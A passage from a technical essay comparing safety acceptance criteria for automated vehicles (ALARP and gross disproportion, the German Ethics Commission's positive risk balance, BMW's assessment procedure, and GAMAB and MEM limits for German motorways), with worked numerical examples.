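The principle goes back to a personal-injury claim, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. According to a post on a safety practitioners' forum, *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a collapsing wall crushed a miner at a Welsh colliery in November 1947. The mine's owner had a duty to prevent danger so far as was reasonably practicable, and the Court of Appeal had to decide what that meant. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it,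 and could omit a physically possible precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses the same qualification, requiring employers and others who create risks at work to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in Great Britain, treats this phrase and ALARP as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

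Edwards is an imperfect precedent for the Act. The trade magazine SHP notes that it was a civil case decided before the Act, which creates criminal offences. The forum post adds that the House of Lords dropped the word "grossly" in a similar mining case, Marshall v Gotham, in 1954. HSE still applies the gross disproportion test, which requires more of employers than simply weighing costs against benefits would.

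### The three bands

HSE first published its framework for tolerable risk in 1988, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets it out in full. The framework divides risks into three bands, with these guideline limits:

| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
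| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Take every reasonably practicable measure |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The duty to take reasonably practicable measures therefore applies even in the lowest band. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles (HSE, 2025).

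The middle band is wide enough to include both British road traffic, which killed about one person in 16,800 in 1999, and MEM's limit of one in 100,000. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, about one worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000, far below the limit of one in 1,000. HSE also describes the limits as guidelines to apply with common sense, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that people often misapply such targets.

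Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. For a major industrial site, HSE regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years average 0.01 a year. If 10,000 neighbours share that risk equally, each has a yearly risk of one in a million, which is on the edge of broadly acceptable for an individual even though the site is at the limit of what HSE tolerates for society. HSE derived this limit from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable. It warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, and nobody has shown that it would suit a faulty software update in a fleet of cars.

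### Gross disproportion

An employer may leave out a safety measure only if

C ÷ B > D

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the harm it prevents and D is the disproportion factor. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis D is 1, so a measure is worth taking only if its benefits exceed its cost. Under ALARP D is higher, and the employer may have to take a measure that costs several times its benefits.

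Neither the courts nor HSE has set a value for D. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from figures submitted to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. In *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), the pipeline operators' association UKOPA recommends 10 to members that have not established their own values.

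To calculate B, analysts put a price on preventing a death, based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE used £1 million in 2001. The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000, which also includes financial costs such as lost output.

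Most decisions need no such calculation. HSE inspectors first ask whether the employer follows recognised good practice, and an employer who wants to do something else must show that the alternative works at least as well. A cost-benefit analysis cannot justify ignoring good practice, and it cannot be the only argument that a risk is ALARP. The analysis matters most for new technology, where good practice may not exist yet.

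### Example: a redundant sensor

Suppose an operator of 10,000 robotaxis could add a second sensor to each car to detect pedestrians when the first sensor fails. Buying, fitting and maintaining the second sensor would cost £2,500 per car over the car's life, or £25 million for the fleet. Engineers estimate that the added sensors would prevent four deaths in that time. If each prevented death is valued at £2,264,000, the benefit is about £9.1 million, so the cost is about 2.8 times the benefit.

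| Disproportion factor | Highest cost the operator must accept | Verdict on the £25 million sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £9.1 million | May leave it out |
| 2 | £18.1 million | May leave it out |
| 3 | £27.2 million | Must fit it |
| 10 | £90.6 million | Must fit it |

Whether the sensor is required depends on whether the factor is 2 or 3, and both values are on the nuclear inspectors' list. Since the factor rises with the existing risk, an operator with a dangerous fleet might have to fit the sensor while one with a safer fleet could leave it out, even if it would save four lives in each. This follows from a remark in the Edwards judgment that cost should count for less as the risk grows. Raising the factor with the risk favours people who already bear a high risk, but it does not save the most lives possible with a limited budget.

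Whether the operator must fit the sensor also depends on which costs and benefits it counts. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, says analysts should include prevented injuries and subtract any savings from the cost. Suppose the sensor also prevents 40 injuries, each worth £45,600 by HSE's figures, and saves £5 million in repairs. The benefit rises to £10.9 million and the net cost falls to £20 million. The cost is then 1.8 times the benefit, so the operator must fit the sensor even at a factor of 2.

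The estimate of four deaths is uncertain. According to the checklist, inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a cost only slightly over the threshold is weak grounds for rejecting a measure. The original calculation's cost-to-benefit ratio of 2.8 is only 40% above a threshold of 2. If the sensor would prevent twelve deaths instead of four, its benefits would exceed its cost. An operator would need better data or deliberately cautious estimates to justify leaving it out.

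### More than parity, with no fixed target

ALARP can require further safety measures even when automated cars are already as safe as human drivers. Suppose the robotaxis already kill half as many people per kilometre as human drivers, and the price of the sensor falls to £500 per car. Fitting the whole fleet then costs £5 million, which is less than the value of the four lives alone, so the operator must fit the sensor whatever disproportion factor is used.

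HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that ALARP does not require standards to rise continually. Employers should review new safety methods from time to time, but upgrading old equipment may cost too much for the safety it adds. A sensor that is cheap to include in a new car might therefore be compulsory in new cars but optional in cars already on the road. Competitors do not have to match one company's high standard until HSE recognises it as good practice.

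ALARP can also accept an automated system that is less safe than human drivers. A system that killed one person in 12,000 each year would pose a higher risk than British roads did in 1999, but that risk would still be below the upper limit for the public. If every further improvement cost far more than it gained, the risk bands alone would give no reason to refuse the system. The rule on good practice might give one, but only if the regulator treated competent human driving as the good practice to match.

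ALARP sets fixed numbers only at the edges of its risk bands. The automated cars that failed MEM at 5 × 10⁻⁵ fall in the middle band, so they could operate if their makers had taken every reasonably practicable measure. A metro at 5 × 10⁻⁶ passes the original MEM limit, but under ALARP its operator still has to justify each measure it leaves out. The operator cannot show that it has met this duty by driving any test distance, and the strength of its justification depends on how thoroughly it searched for possible measures.

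The calculation leaves out some of the harm that a safety measure can cause. For example, HSE says a railway operator need not consider whether higher fares will lead passengers to drive instead, which is more dangerous, because the operator cannot control that choice. HSE leaves such questions to government. If the cost of the second sensor raised robotaxi fares, and six more people died because they drove themselves, the operator's analysis would still show four lives saved.

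### Who estimates the costs, and who checks

In Asquith's words, the computation is to be made "by the owner". The owner saves money if the cost of a measure looks high and its benefit looks low, and usually knows more about both than the regulator does.

British practice limits this advantage. The owner has to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate, and HSE does not consider whether the owner can afford it. Under the checklist, the owner also cannot count the cost of a "deluxe" version where a standard one would do. If a shutdown makes a measure expensive, the owner must show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the result. Oil left in the ground during work on a platform does not count as lost production, because the company can extract it later.

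These rules do not make the estimates uniform. After reviewing the rail industry, the regulator ORR (2025) found that companies could assess the costs and benefits of safety measures more consistently. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026) reports that the industry has since responded with better guidance and analytical tools. Inconsistent methods could lead two companies to opposite conclusions about the same measure, but they do not prove that companies bias the figures in their own favour.

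The benefit of preventing a rare disaster is harder to value. The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 240. Analysts put its frequency at one in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the harm by the probability gives a benefit of £8,200 for eliminating the explosion. Even if the company had to spend up to 10 times the benefit, its limit would be about £82,000. If the true frequency were one in 1,000 per year, the limit would be £8.2 million. The plant would probably run for 25 years without an explosion at either rate, so its safety record would do little to show which estimate was right.

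The usual response is to be cautious. UKOPA's 2026 guide says that being unable to assess a measure's benefit with enough certainty is not a reason to do nothing. HSE suggests building credible scenarios and, where knowledge is poor, giving more weight to the consequences than to the likelihood. This prevents a company from dismissing a possible disaster with a convenient guess, but it does not tell the company when it has spent enough, which was the purpose of the disproportion factor.

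ALARP also relies on someone reviewing the owner's judgement. In Britain, the courts ultimately decide what was reasonably practicable. HSE inspects workplaces, can order dangerous work to stop and secured over 300 convictions in 2024/25. Penalties can include up to two years in prison and unlimited fines. If a country adopted ALARP without such inspectors and courts, developers could interpret "reasonably practicable" however suited them.

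Regulators can review risks before an accident happens. In Britain, some hazardous activities need HSE's consent before they start, and some operators must submit a safety case showing that their risks are ALARP. Prior review matters more as the possible harm grows, because a conviction after a catastrophe can't protect its victims. But it requires a regulator with enough expertise to notice when an operator has left out a safety measure or overstated the cost of one.

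### Does ISO 26262 follow ALARP?

The definition of safety in ISO 26262, which *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) adopts for its review of 86 papers, includes no test of cost against benefit. It therefore does not support the claim, made in the literature on automated driving, that the standard follows ALARP. Cost is also not among the ratings that determine the standard's integrity levels.

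A carmaker could therefore apply every measure listed for a given integrity level and still fail ALARP by leaving out a cheap improvement that is not on the list. But HSE accepts standards from bodies such as ISO as possible sources of good practice, so a British manufacturer could cite compliance with ISO 26262 as part of an ALARP argument. Cieslik and colleagues note that UL 4600 and the British guidance PAS 1881 both refer to ALARP.

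## Positive risk balance: less harm than human driving

Positive risk balance requires an automated car to cause less harm than human driving before it can be licensed, whereas ALARP can allow a car that is more dangerous than a human driver.

The principle comes from a commission on the ethics of automated driving that Germany's federal transport minister appointed. It first met in September 2016, with Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, as chair. The other 13 members included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national motoring club and the federation of consumer organisations. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published that June, contains twenty rules and concentrates on Levels 4 and 5 of driving automation.

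### What the rules require

Rule 2 contains the principle and lets the state license an automated system only if the system "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm" relative to human driving. A system that fails this condition should get no licence, but one that meets it may still fail another rule. For example, rule 14 accepts automated driving only if conceivable attacks on it would not lastingly destroy people's confidence in road transport. A fleet with an excellent accident record but an easily hacked update server would satisfy rule 2 and fail rule 14.

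Rule 3 makes the state responsible for licensing and monitoring, and tolerates "technologically unavoidable residual risks" if the balance is positive. It does not excuse risks that the developer could have avoided. Suppose a robotaxi fleet kills half as many people as human drivers would, but a third of the people it kills are cyclists whom a better night camera would have detected. The balance is positive, but rule 3 does not excuse the cyclists' deaths. Rule 5 requires the technology to prevent accidents wherever this is "practically possible", by any technical means from better sensors and brakes to keeping the cars out of traffic they cannot handle.

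Rule 5 therefore partly serves the same purpose as ALARP, but it has no disproportion factor. The operator who wanted to leave out a £25 million sensor could not cite a cost ratio from the commission's rules, although it could argue about what "practically" means. The commission is more lenient about liability. It compares a death caused by an automated system with one caused by a faulty airbag. The death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected.

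Once the cars are on the road, rule 11 requires manufacturers and operators to keep monitoring and improving them where this is technologically possible and reasonable. Rule 2 alone would not require this, because its benchmark is always human driving. If a fleet caused a quarter as much harm as human drivers and a software update raised that to half as much, the risk balance would still be positive.

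In contrast to rule 2, rule 6 supports introducing automated driving. If the technology can prevent harm, introducing it "may be socially and ethically mandated". This applies to making the technology available. The commission considers a legal duty to use fully automated cars ethically questionable, and does not think a general gain in safety is enough to justify one.

A regulator who follows both rules can err in two ways. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, refusing a system that would kill 800 leads to 200 avoidable deaths a year, and so does licensing one that kills 1,200. Rule 2 puts the burden of proof on the new system, so a regulator who cannot tell whether the system is safer than human drivers should refuse the licence and accept that waiting may lead to avoidable deaths.

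None of the rules sets a minimum reduction, so a system that causes 1% less harm satisfies rule 2. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe how widely opinions differ on how large the reduction should be. One well-known report argued for deploying cars that are 10% safer than human drivers. Liu and colleagues found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

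### A forecast, with no date attached

A system has to "promise" less harm, so the regulator is judging a forecast. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) treats this as the main difficulty, because even with an agreed definition of the balance, someone has to decide before deployment whether a car will achieve it. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues describe how their employer, Waymo, predicts performance from simulation, closed courses and road tests, and later checks the prediction against what happens on the road.

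Minor crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so developers can measure their rate sooner and use it to predict deaths. Koopman and Widen doubt that such predictions are reliable. Developers usually assume in making them that failures are independent of each other, but every car in a fleet has the same computer driver. A defective update, or a power cut that knocks out a city's traffic lights, could cause many severe crashes on one day, and a long record of minor crashes would give no warning.

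Rule 2 also sets no date by which harm must fall. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year, while an immature automated system would kill 120 a year for two years and then, after its developer had learned from the crashes, 50 a year for the next three. Over five years, 390 people would die instead of 500, so licensing the system would promise a diminution in harm, even though 40 more people would die in the first two years.

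Koopman and Widen object that acting on this argument raises the risk for people on the road now in the hope that the technology will mature. The commission's wording supports them. Rule 2 places the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations", and rule 18 bars self-learning systems that do not already meet the safety requirements. On this reading, a system must already be safer than human driving when it gets its licence.

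### Stricter than GAMAB

GAMAB accepts a new system if its risk is no greater than that of the reference system. Positive risk balance requires an automated vehicle's risk to be lower than a human driver's. If human driving is the reference, a computer that drove exactly like the average human would satisfy GAMAB but not positive risk balance.

Two measured accident rates are almost never exactly equal, so the difference between "at least as safe" and "safer" matters more for the kind of argument a developer can make than for comparing the rates. Listing the differences between a new system and an existing one, as in a GAMAB comparison, shows only that safety has not fallen, so it cannot establish a positive balance. Betschinske and colleagues similarly note that a GAMAB criterion can come from the acceptance criteria of comparable, established systems, while positive risk balance calls for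 an analysis of how much the new system reduces risk.

Many authors blur the distinction between "safer" and "at least as safe". Koopman and Widen quote the commission's "diminution" but define positive risk balance as a computer driver being "no less safe" than a human one, and ideally safer. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* makes the opposite mistake, describing GAMAB as requiring a new system to be safer than existing ones. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* distinguishes the two, calling "at least as safe" a common approach and reserving the name positive risk balance for a car that is safer. Cieslik and colleagues also use the strict definition, requiring the system to show "superior performance".

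The looser wording, "no less safe", can allow a system that is less safe than human drivers to pass when data are scarce. If human drivers would be expected to have four injury crashes over the test distance, automated cars that were exactly as safe would have six or more about one time in five. A developer whose cars had six might therefore argue that the difference is not statistically significant, but could not present the result as evidence of less harm.

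### Which driver, and in which car?

The commission wrote "human driving" without specifying which drivers it meant. A 2019 white paper by car makers and suppliers, which Koopman and Widen quote, uses "an average human driver". That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Excluding impaired drivers from the human baseline can change whether an automated car meets the criterion. Suppose impaired drivers cover 2% of the distance and cause 30% of the fatal crashes. Unimpaired drivers then cause 70% of the crashes over 98% of the distance, so their fatal crash rate is 29% below the average for all drivers. An automated car with a rate 20% below that average would have a rate 12% higher than unimpaired drivers.

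The comparison also depends on how attentive the human driver is assumed to be. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran Waymo's system and a model of a human driver through reconstructions of fatal crashes. According to The Robot Report, the crashes happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and the model represented a driver who is never impaired, always watches the danger and reacts as fast as possible. This ideal driver prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. A system that prevented half of the crashes would have done better than the people who were actually driving but worse than the ideal driver. Waymo's system avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

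These simulations show how well a driver responds once a conflict has begun. They do not give a crash rate per kilometre for attentive drivers, so a regulator cannot simply use them in place of the accident statistics. STRMTG's benchmark of a "competent and careful" driver has the same problem, because no police force keeps separate statistics for such drivers.

If the aim is to reduce deaths, the average driver is the natural benchmark only when automated cars replace average driving. A robotaxi that mostly takes people home from bars at night may replace some very dangerous driving, so comparing it with the average driver would understate its benefit. One that mostly replaces sober taxi drivers has to beat a better-than-average record to reduce deaths.

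A comparison with human driving depends on the car as much as the driver. Koopman and Widen describe a new automated car with the latest safety features, driving on empty city streets in fair weather. Its developer compares it with the statistical average, which is a person in a 12-year-old car with outdated safety equipment, sometimes on dangerous secondary roads, at dusk or in snow. The new car could appear safer even if its computer drove worse than a person would.

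They call one version of this a "risk subsidy". Their hypothetical automated cars have a fatality rate 10% below the average, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack. The figures below extend their example by assuming a fatality rate for a human driver in the new car.

| Who drives | Car | Deaths over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Average car on the road | 100 |
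| Human | New car with emergency braking | 75 |
| Computer | New car with emergency braking | 90 |

The computer passes when compared with the average car, but it causes 20% more deaths than a human driver would in the same new car. Something similar may already have happened with supervised driver assistance. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall which found that, after adjustment, early users of one such feature crashed about 11% more often with it on than with it off, although the cars still compared well with the US fleet.

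*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* compares the automated car with a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle, as in the second row, so it doesn't credit automation with the safety benefits of a newer car. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between a new car with automation and the same car without it. For someone who would otherwise keep driving an old car, the first row is more accurate, and the automated car does reduce that person's risk.

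### Which roads, and which harms?

In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Cities differ too. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a human benchmark for each city where it operates, in crashes per million miles:

| | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a reported injury: human benchmark | 1.98 | 7.47 |
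| Crashes with a reported injury: Waymo | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Difference | 71% lower | 90% lower |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment: human benchmark | 1.35 | 2.11 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment: Waymo | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 79% lower | 85% lower |

A fleet with three injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 60% lower than human drivers in San Francisco but 52% higher than human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have a rate 61% below even the Phoenix benchmark. The choice of baseline changes the size of such a large advantage but not whether the system passes, whereas it can decide whether a system that is only 10% or 20% better gets a licence. Koopman and Widen suggest that requiring a margin of ten times or more would let regulators ignore the smaller differences between baselines, but some systems that reduce harm would then fail.

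The table also shows that the result depends on which crashes count. San Francisco looks almost four times as dangerous as Phoenix by reported injuries, but only about 1.6 times as dangerous by airbag deployments. Neither measure counts deaths, which people usually have in mind when they compare automated cars with human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* recommends also counting major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage.

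A risk balance that covers several kinds of harm needs a weight for each. For example, human drivers might cause one death and 20 serious injuries over a distance in which automated cars cause an average of half a death and 28 serious injuries. If ten serious injuries count as much as one death, the human total is 3 and the automated total is 3.3, so the automated cars fail. If twenty serious injuries count as much as one death, the totals are 2 and 1.9, and the automated cars pass. The commission ranks human life above animals and property, but does not say how many injuries count as much as one death.

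A single total also hides who is harmed, which matters to a commission whose rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another.

### Two readings, and absence of unreasonable risk

"Positive risk balance" has two senses. It can mean a statistical test, which an automated system passes if its calculated accident rate is lower than that of human drivers. It can also mean an ethical principle that the technology should reduce harm, which guides decisions from the first design to the monitoring of cars already sold. BMW uses both senses. Its engineers calculate a balance, but they warn against treating it as a single number to work out at the end of development.

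The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The statistical test can be one of the acceptance criteria that show a system meets this definition. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers need a set of criteria covering hazards from the car's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service (a stranger getting into the car, for example). Comparing collision rates covers these hazards only in part.

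Favarò and colleagues (2025) list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. One compares predicted collision rates at each severity level with a human benchmark adjusted to match the conditions. Others deal with cybersecurity, traffic rules and cars that stop where they obstruct traffic. Favarò and colleagues call choosing between total accident figures and behaviour in single events a "false choice", because a developer needs both. They also consider it impossible at present to combine all the risks in one number. The paper omits the targets, so a reader cannot tell how much safer than the human benchmark a release has to be.

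As a principle, positive risk balance helps to interpret the word "unreasonable". In ISO 26262, the word's meaning depends on "valid societal moral concepts", and the commission offers one such concept, that a society may accept machines that kill people if they reduce the harm driving already does. The 2019 white paper seems to use the principle this way. Koopman and Widen note that the paper defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, although its main objective appears to be a positive risk balance, and that the link between the two needs clarifying.

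Without that link, a developer may present a good average as proof that the car is safe. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. These cars would easily pass the statistical test, but a person who killed someone this way would probably be found negligent, and it is hard to see why the same behaviour should be reasonable in a computer. Koopman and Widen conclude that a positive balance is "necessary but insufficient", which is also what rule 2 means.

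### BMW's procedure

In 2022 BMW engineers proposed a procedure for showing a positive risk balance. They first compared existing approval processes with requirements from the commission's report, such as openness to the public and not putting a monetary value on accidents, to find one they could adapt. The second requirement ruled out the standard for medical devices. Aviation did not fit either, because a pilot still supervises the autopilot. The European approval process for medicines came closest, because there too a regulator has to decide on limited data and then watches for rare side effects once people use the product.

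The engineers took over an eight-step method from a project of the European Medicines Agency, known by the acronym PrOACT-URL:

1. Problem: describe the system, where it will drive and which crashes it could affect.
2. Objectives: set the aims, which are to be safer than a human driver and to prevent more risk than the system causes.
3. Alternatives: establish what happens without the system.
4. Consequences: compare the system's crashes with those of human drivers.
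5. Trade-offs: weigh the good effects against the bad ones, for instance in a company committee.
6. Uncertainty: report how far poor data or inaccurate simulations could change the balance.
7. Risk tolerance: decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
8. Linked decisions: check that the decision is consistent with earlier ones and consider what precedent it sets.

The manufacturer carries out the first six steps, and the authority carries out the last two. The method organises the evidence, but the authority still has to decide how much improvement is enough.

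For the comparison, BMW uses the average distance between crashes, which is the distance driven in a year divided by the number of crashes. On German motorways, passenger cars covered between 591 and 782 million km per fatal crash, depending on the year. A target based on the best year would be about a third higher than one based on the worst. BMW therefore averages five years and adds a margin of two standard deviations. With an illustrative average of 690 million km and standard deviation of 70 million km, the target would be 830 million km.

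A second margin covers what engineers do not know about their own system, such as how often it will meet an obstacle on the road. BMW mentions the factor of ten that drug regulators use for doses. The full factor would raise the target in the example to 8.3 billion km, though BMW expects it to shrink as data improve. The first margin would give the same car a stricter target in a small country with few fatal crashes, even if its roads were equally dangerous, because yearly figures fluctuate more there.

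The engineers also had to decide which human crashes belong in the baseline. Their example is a system that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h. A human driver's crash at 180 km/h lies outside its operational design domain, but the system would have prevented it by never going that fast. BMW counts such crashes, which makes human driving look worse and the target easier to meet. Preventing them is a real benefit, but a speed limiter in an ordinary car would provide it too, so counting them comes close to a risk subsidy.

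### A simulated balance of minus 31.8%

If a manufacturer sells 5,000 such cars a year and each drives 5,000 km a year on motorways, the fleet would cover only about 310 million km in five years, roughly half the distance between two fatal crashes. BMW therefore relies on simulation before launch. In 2023 its engineers published a worked example for an imaginary Level 3 system. During development they split the overall target into limits for the situations the car will meet, such as a limit on crashes during lane changes, and check each limit with simulations and road tests.

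The final assessment uses two kinds of simulation. Short ones begin with a conflict and measure how often it ends in a crash, first with a model of a human driver and then with the automated system. Longer ones simulate ordinary traffic and measure how often each conflict arises. Both are necessary because an automated car can change how often conflicts arise. For example, it keeps a larger gap to the car in front, so other drivers cut in more often. If cut-ins became 20% more frequent and each was 57.3% less likely to end in a crash, as in BMW's simulation, crashes from cut-ins would fall by 49% (1.2 × 0.427 ≈ 0.51).

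The system did better than the human model in most situations, especially in rear-end conflicts. Its crash rate was 29.2% lower when approaching a reduced speed limit and 11.5% lower when passing a motorway entrance. It did no better, or slightly worse, when approaching the end of a traffic jam or when a pedestrian ran across the motorway, although its collisions with pedestrians were less severe. It also created a new danger by braking to a standstill in its lane when the person in the car ignored a request to take over, which caused additional crashes in some simulations.

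The engineers weighted each type of conflict by its share of national accident statistics, calculated 31.8% fewer crashes overall, and presumed that the system would achieve a positive balance. This means 47% more distance between crashes, well above the 20% that the first margin requires in the illustration but far short of a factor of ten. The total includes crashes of every severity, so deaths would not necessarily fall by the same proportion.

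The result also depends on the model of the human driver. If the model crashes more often than real people do, the automated system looks better than it is. BMW cannot use national statistics to estimate how often the system will stop in its lane, because human drivers have no equivalent manoeuvre. It has to estimate that frequency from its own technical data and expects it to be very low.

Once the cars are on sale, BMW would check the forecast by recording crashes and dangerous situations. Near misses provide data sooner than severe crashes, but researchers do not fully know how the two are related. BMW would also need new crash data for ordinary cars, because the human baseline improves as more of those cars brake automatically.

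## The four criteria applied to one motorway system

BMW's engineers tested their hypothetical motorway system against positive risk balance alone. Junietz and colleagues had earlier worked out what several criteria would require of such a system. They assumed an automated car that drives on German motorways and a typical user who travels 4,000 km a year on them at an average of 100 km/h. Their limits apply to fatal accidents.

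### The limits side by side

Human drivers on German motorways have one fatal accident per 660 million km, or 1.52 × 10⁻⁹ per km. This rate is the GAMAB limit, and positive risk balance requires a lower one. The MEM limit is the ceiling updated with recent mortality rates. EN 50126 gives no values for the edges of the ALARP band, so the values used here come from an engineering consultancy. The upper edge is roughly the yearly risk of dying on the road, and the lower edge is roughly the chance of being struck by lightning.

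| Criterion | Limit per user per year | Limit per km | Distance per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP, upper edge | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 40 million km |
| GAMAB | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁹ | 660 million km |
| Positive risk balance | Below 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Below 1.52 × 10⁻⁹ | Over 660 million km |
| MEM | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 billion km |
| ALARP, lower edge | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 40 billion km |

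The authors call the results comparable and consistent but concede that the range is broad. The GAMAB and MEM limits differ by a factor of 2.4. Both fall inside the ALARP band, but almost any plausible limit would, because the band spans a factor of 1,000.

GAMAB and MEM give similar limits partly because the annual distance is 4,000 km. The two limits are equal for someone who travels about 1,600 km a year, and the gap grows with each kilometre beyond that. At 40,000 km a year, a car at the GAMAB limit exposes its user to 24 times the risk that MEM allows.

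Fatal accidents are also only part of the harm. Human drivers on these motorways have a severe-injury accident every 53.2 million km and one with lighter injuries every 12.5 million km. The authors assume that each level of severity counts ten times as much as the one below. With those weights, fatal accidents make up about 35% of the total harm and severe-injury accidents make up 43%. An automated car that halved fatal accidents but had 50% more severe-injury accidents would meet the GAMAB limit in the table but cause 4% more harm overall.

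### Adding the MEM allowance to the GAMAB limit

For the car's users, Junietz and colleagues add the two limits together:

1.52 × 10⁻⁹ + (2.5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 4,000) ≈ 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ per km

This equals 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. They argue that a new technology brings new risks, and that users can accept some additional risk because they also benefit from the technology.

A car at the combined limit fails both GAMAB and MEM, because it has 41% more fatal accidents than human drivers and 3.4 times the yearly risk that MEM allows. A regulator who wanted the car to satisfy both criteria would use the lower limit, not the sum. By the paper's figures, German motorway traffic came to about 244 billion km in 2016. At that volume, there would be about 370 fatal accidents a year at the GAMAB rate and about 520 at the combined limit.

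The addition does make sense under Haugen and Rausand's version of MEM, which limits only the increase in mortality. A driver who switches to the automated car gives up a yearly risk of 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. If the switch may add at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the new risk can be up to 8.6 × 10⁻⁶. But this applies MEM to a net change, using the GAMAB figure only as the starting point and dropping GAMAB's requirement that the new system be no worse. If each later generation of cars could add the same allowance to the previous generation's risk, the fifth would be three times as dangerous as human driving is now.

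The authors support their sum by noting that it is of the same order as the risk people accept at work, but this check is weaker than it looks. The older literature put the accepted risk at work at 10⁻⁵ a year, and the authors recommend cutting such figures to a quarter because mortality has fallen. That gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, well below their limit for users. They also quote a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per kilometre for risk at work, which matches neither the old figure nor the corrected one.

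Consent is a better defence. Someone has to buy the system and switch it on, and the paper suggests that users could accept even higher risks if they know about them, as motorcyclists do. But the owner's consent doesn't cover a child in the back seat or the people in the next car.

### Other road users

Junietz and colleagues expect people in other cars to be especially critical of new types of accident, such as those caused by a software fault or a cyberattack, even if the total number of accidents falls. They therefore limit the risk from such accidents to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per person per year, a quarter of the older figure for dangers that people do not choose. Over 4,000 km, this is 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ per km if all the other cars are automated. If only a share µ of them are, the limit is

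f ≤ 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ ÷ µ

The limit tightens as the fleet grows because motorists meet more automated cars. If they meet twice as many, each car must be half as dangerous to keep a motorist's risk the same. At a market share of 1% the limit is 6.25 × 10⁻⁹ per km, at 10% it is 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, and at 50% it is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. The permitted total stays at about 15 fatal accidents a year in 2016 traffic. According to the paper's calculations, the per-km limit becomes stricter than the one for users once Germany has about 1.6 million automated vehicles.

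The calculation does not count the accidents that the cars prevent. If they prevented 100 fatal accidents of existing kinds each year and caused 16 of a new kind, they would fail. The authors leave out the benefit because they believe non-users will acknowledge it only if the difference in accident statistics is undeniable. This may predict public opinion well, but it does not explain why a regulator should give more weight to the 16 accidents caused than to the 100 prevented.

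A regulator would also have to decide which accidents are new. If a car stops in its lane for no good reason and is hit from behind, the type of accident is common but the cause is unusual. As the authors note, no non-users remain at a market share of 100%, so the strictest value of the limit protects nobody.

### Society: more risk at first, less later

For society as a whole, the authors ask how large an increase in the total number of fatal accidents would be noticeable. The fatal accident rate on German motorways falls over time but fluctuates around its trend. For 2010 to 2016 they calculate a standard deviation, σ, of 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per km, or about 23 fatal accidents a year. Wachenfeld had calculated 39 in an earlier dissertation, using the years 1992 to 2014.

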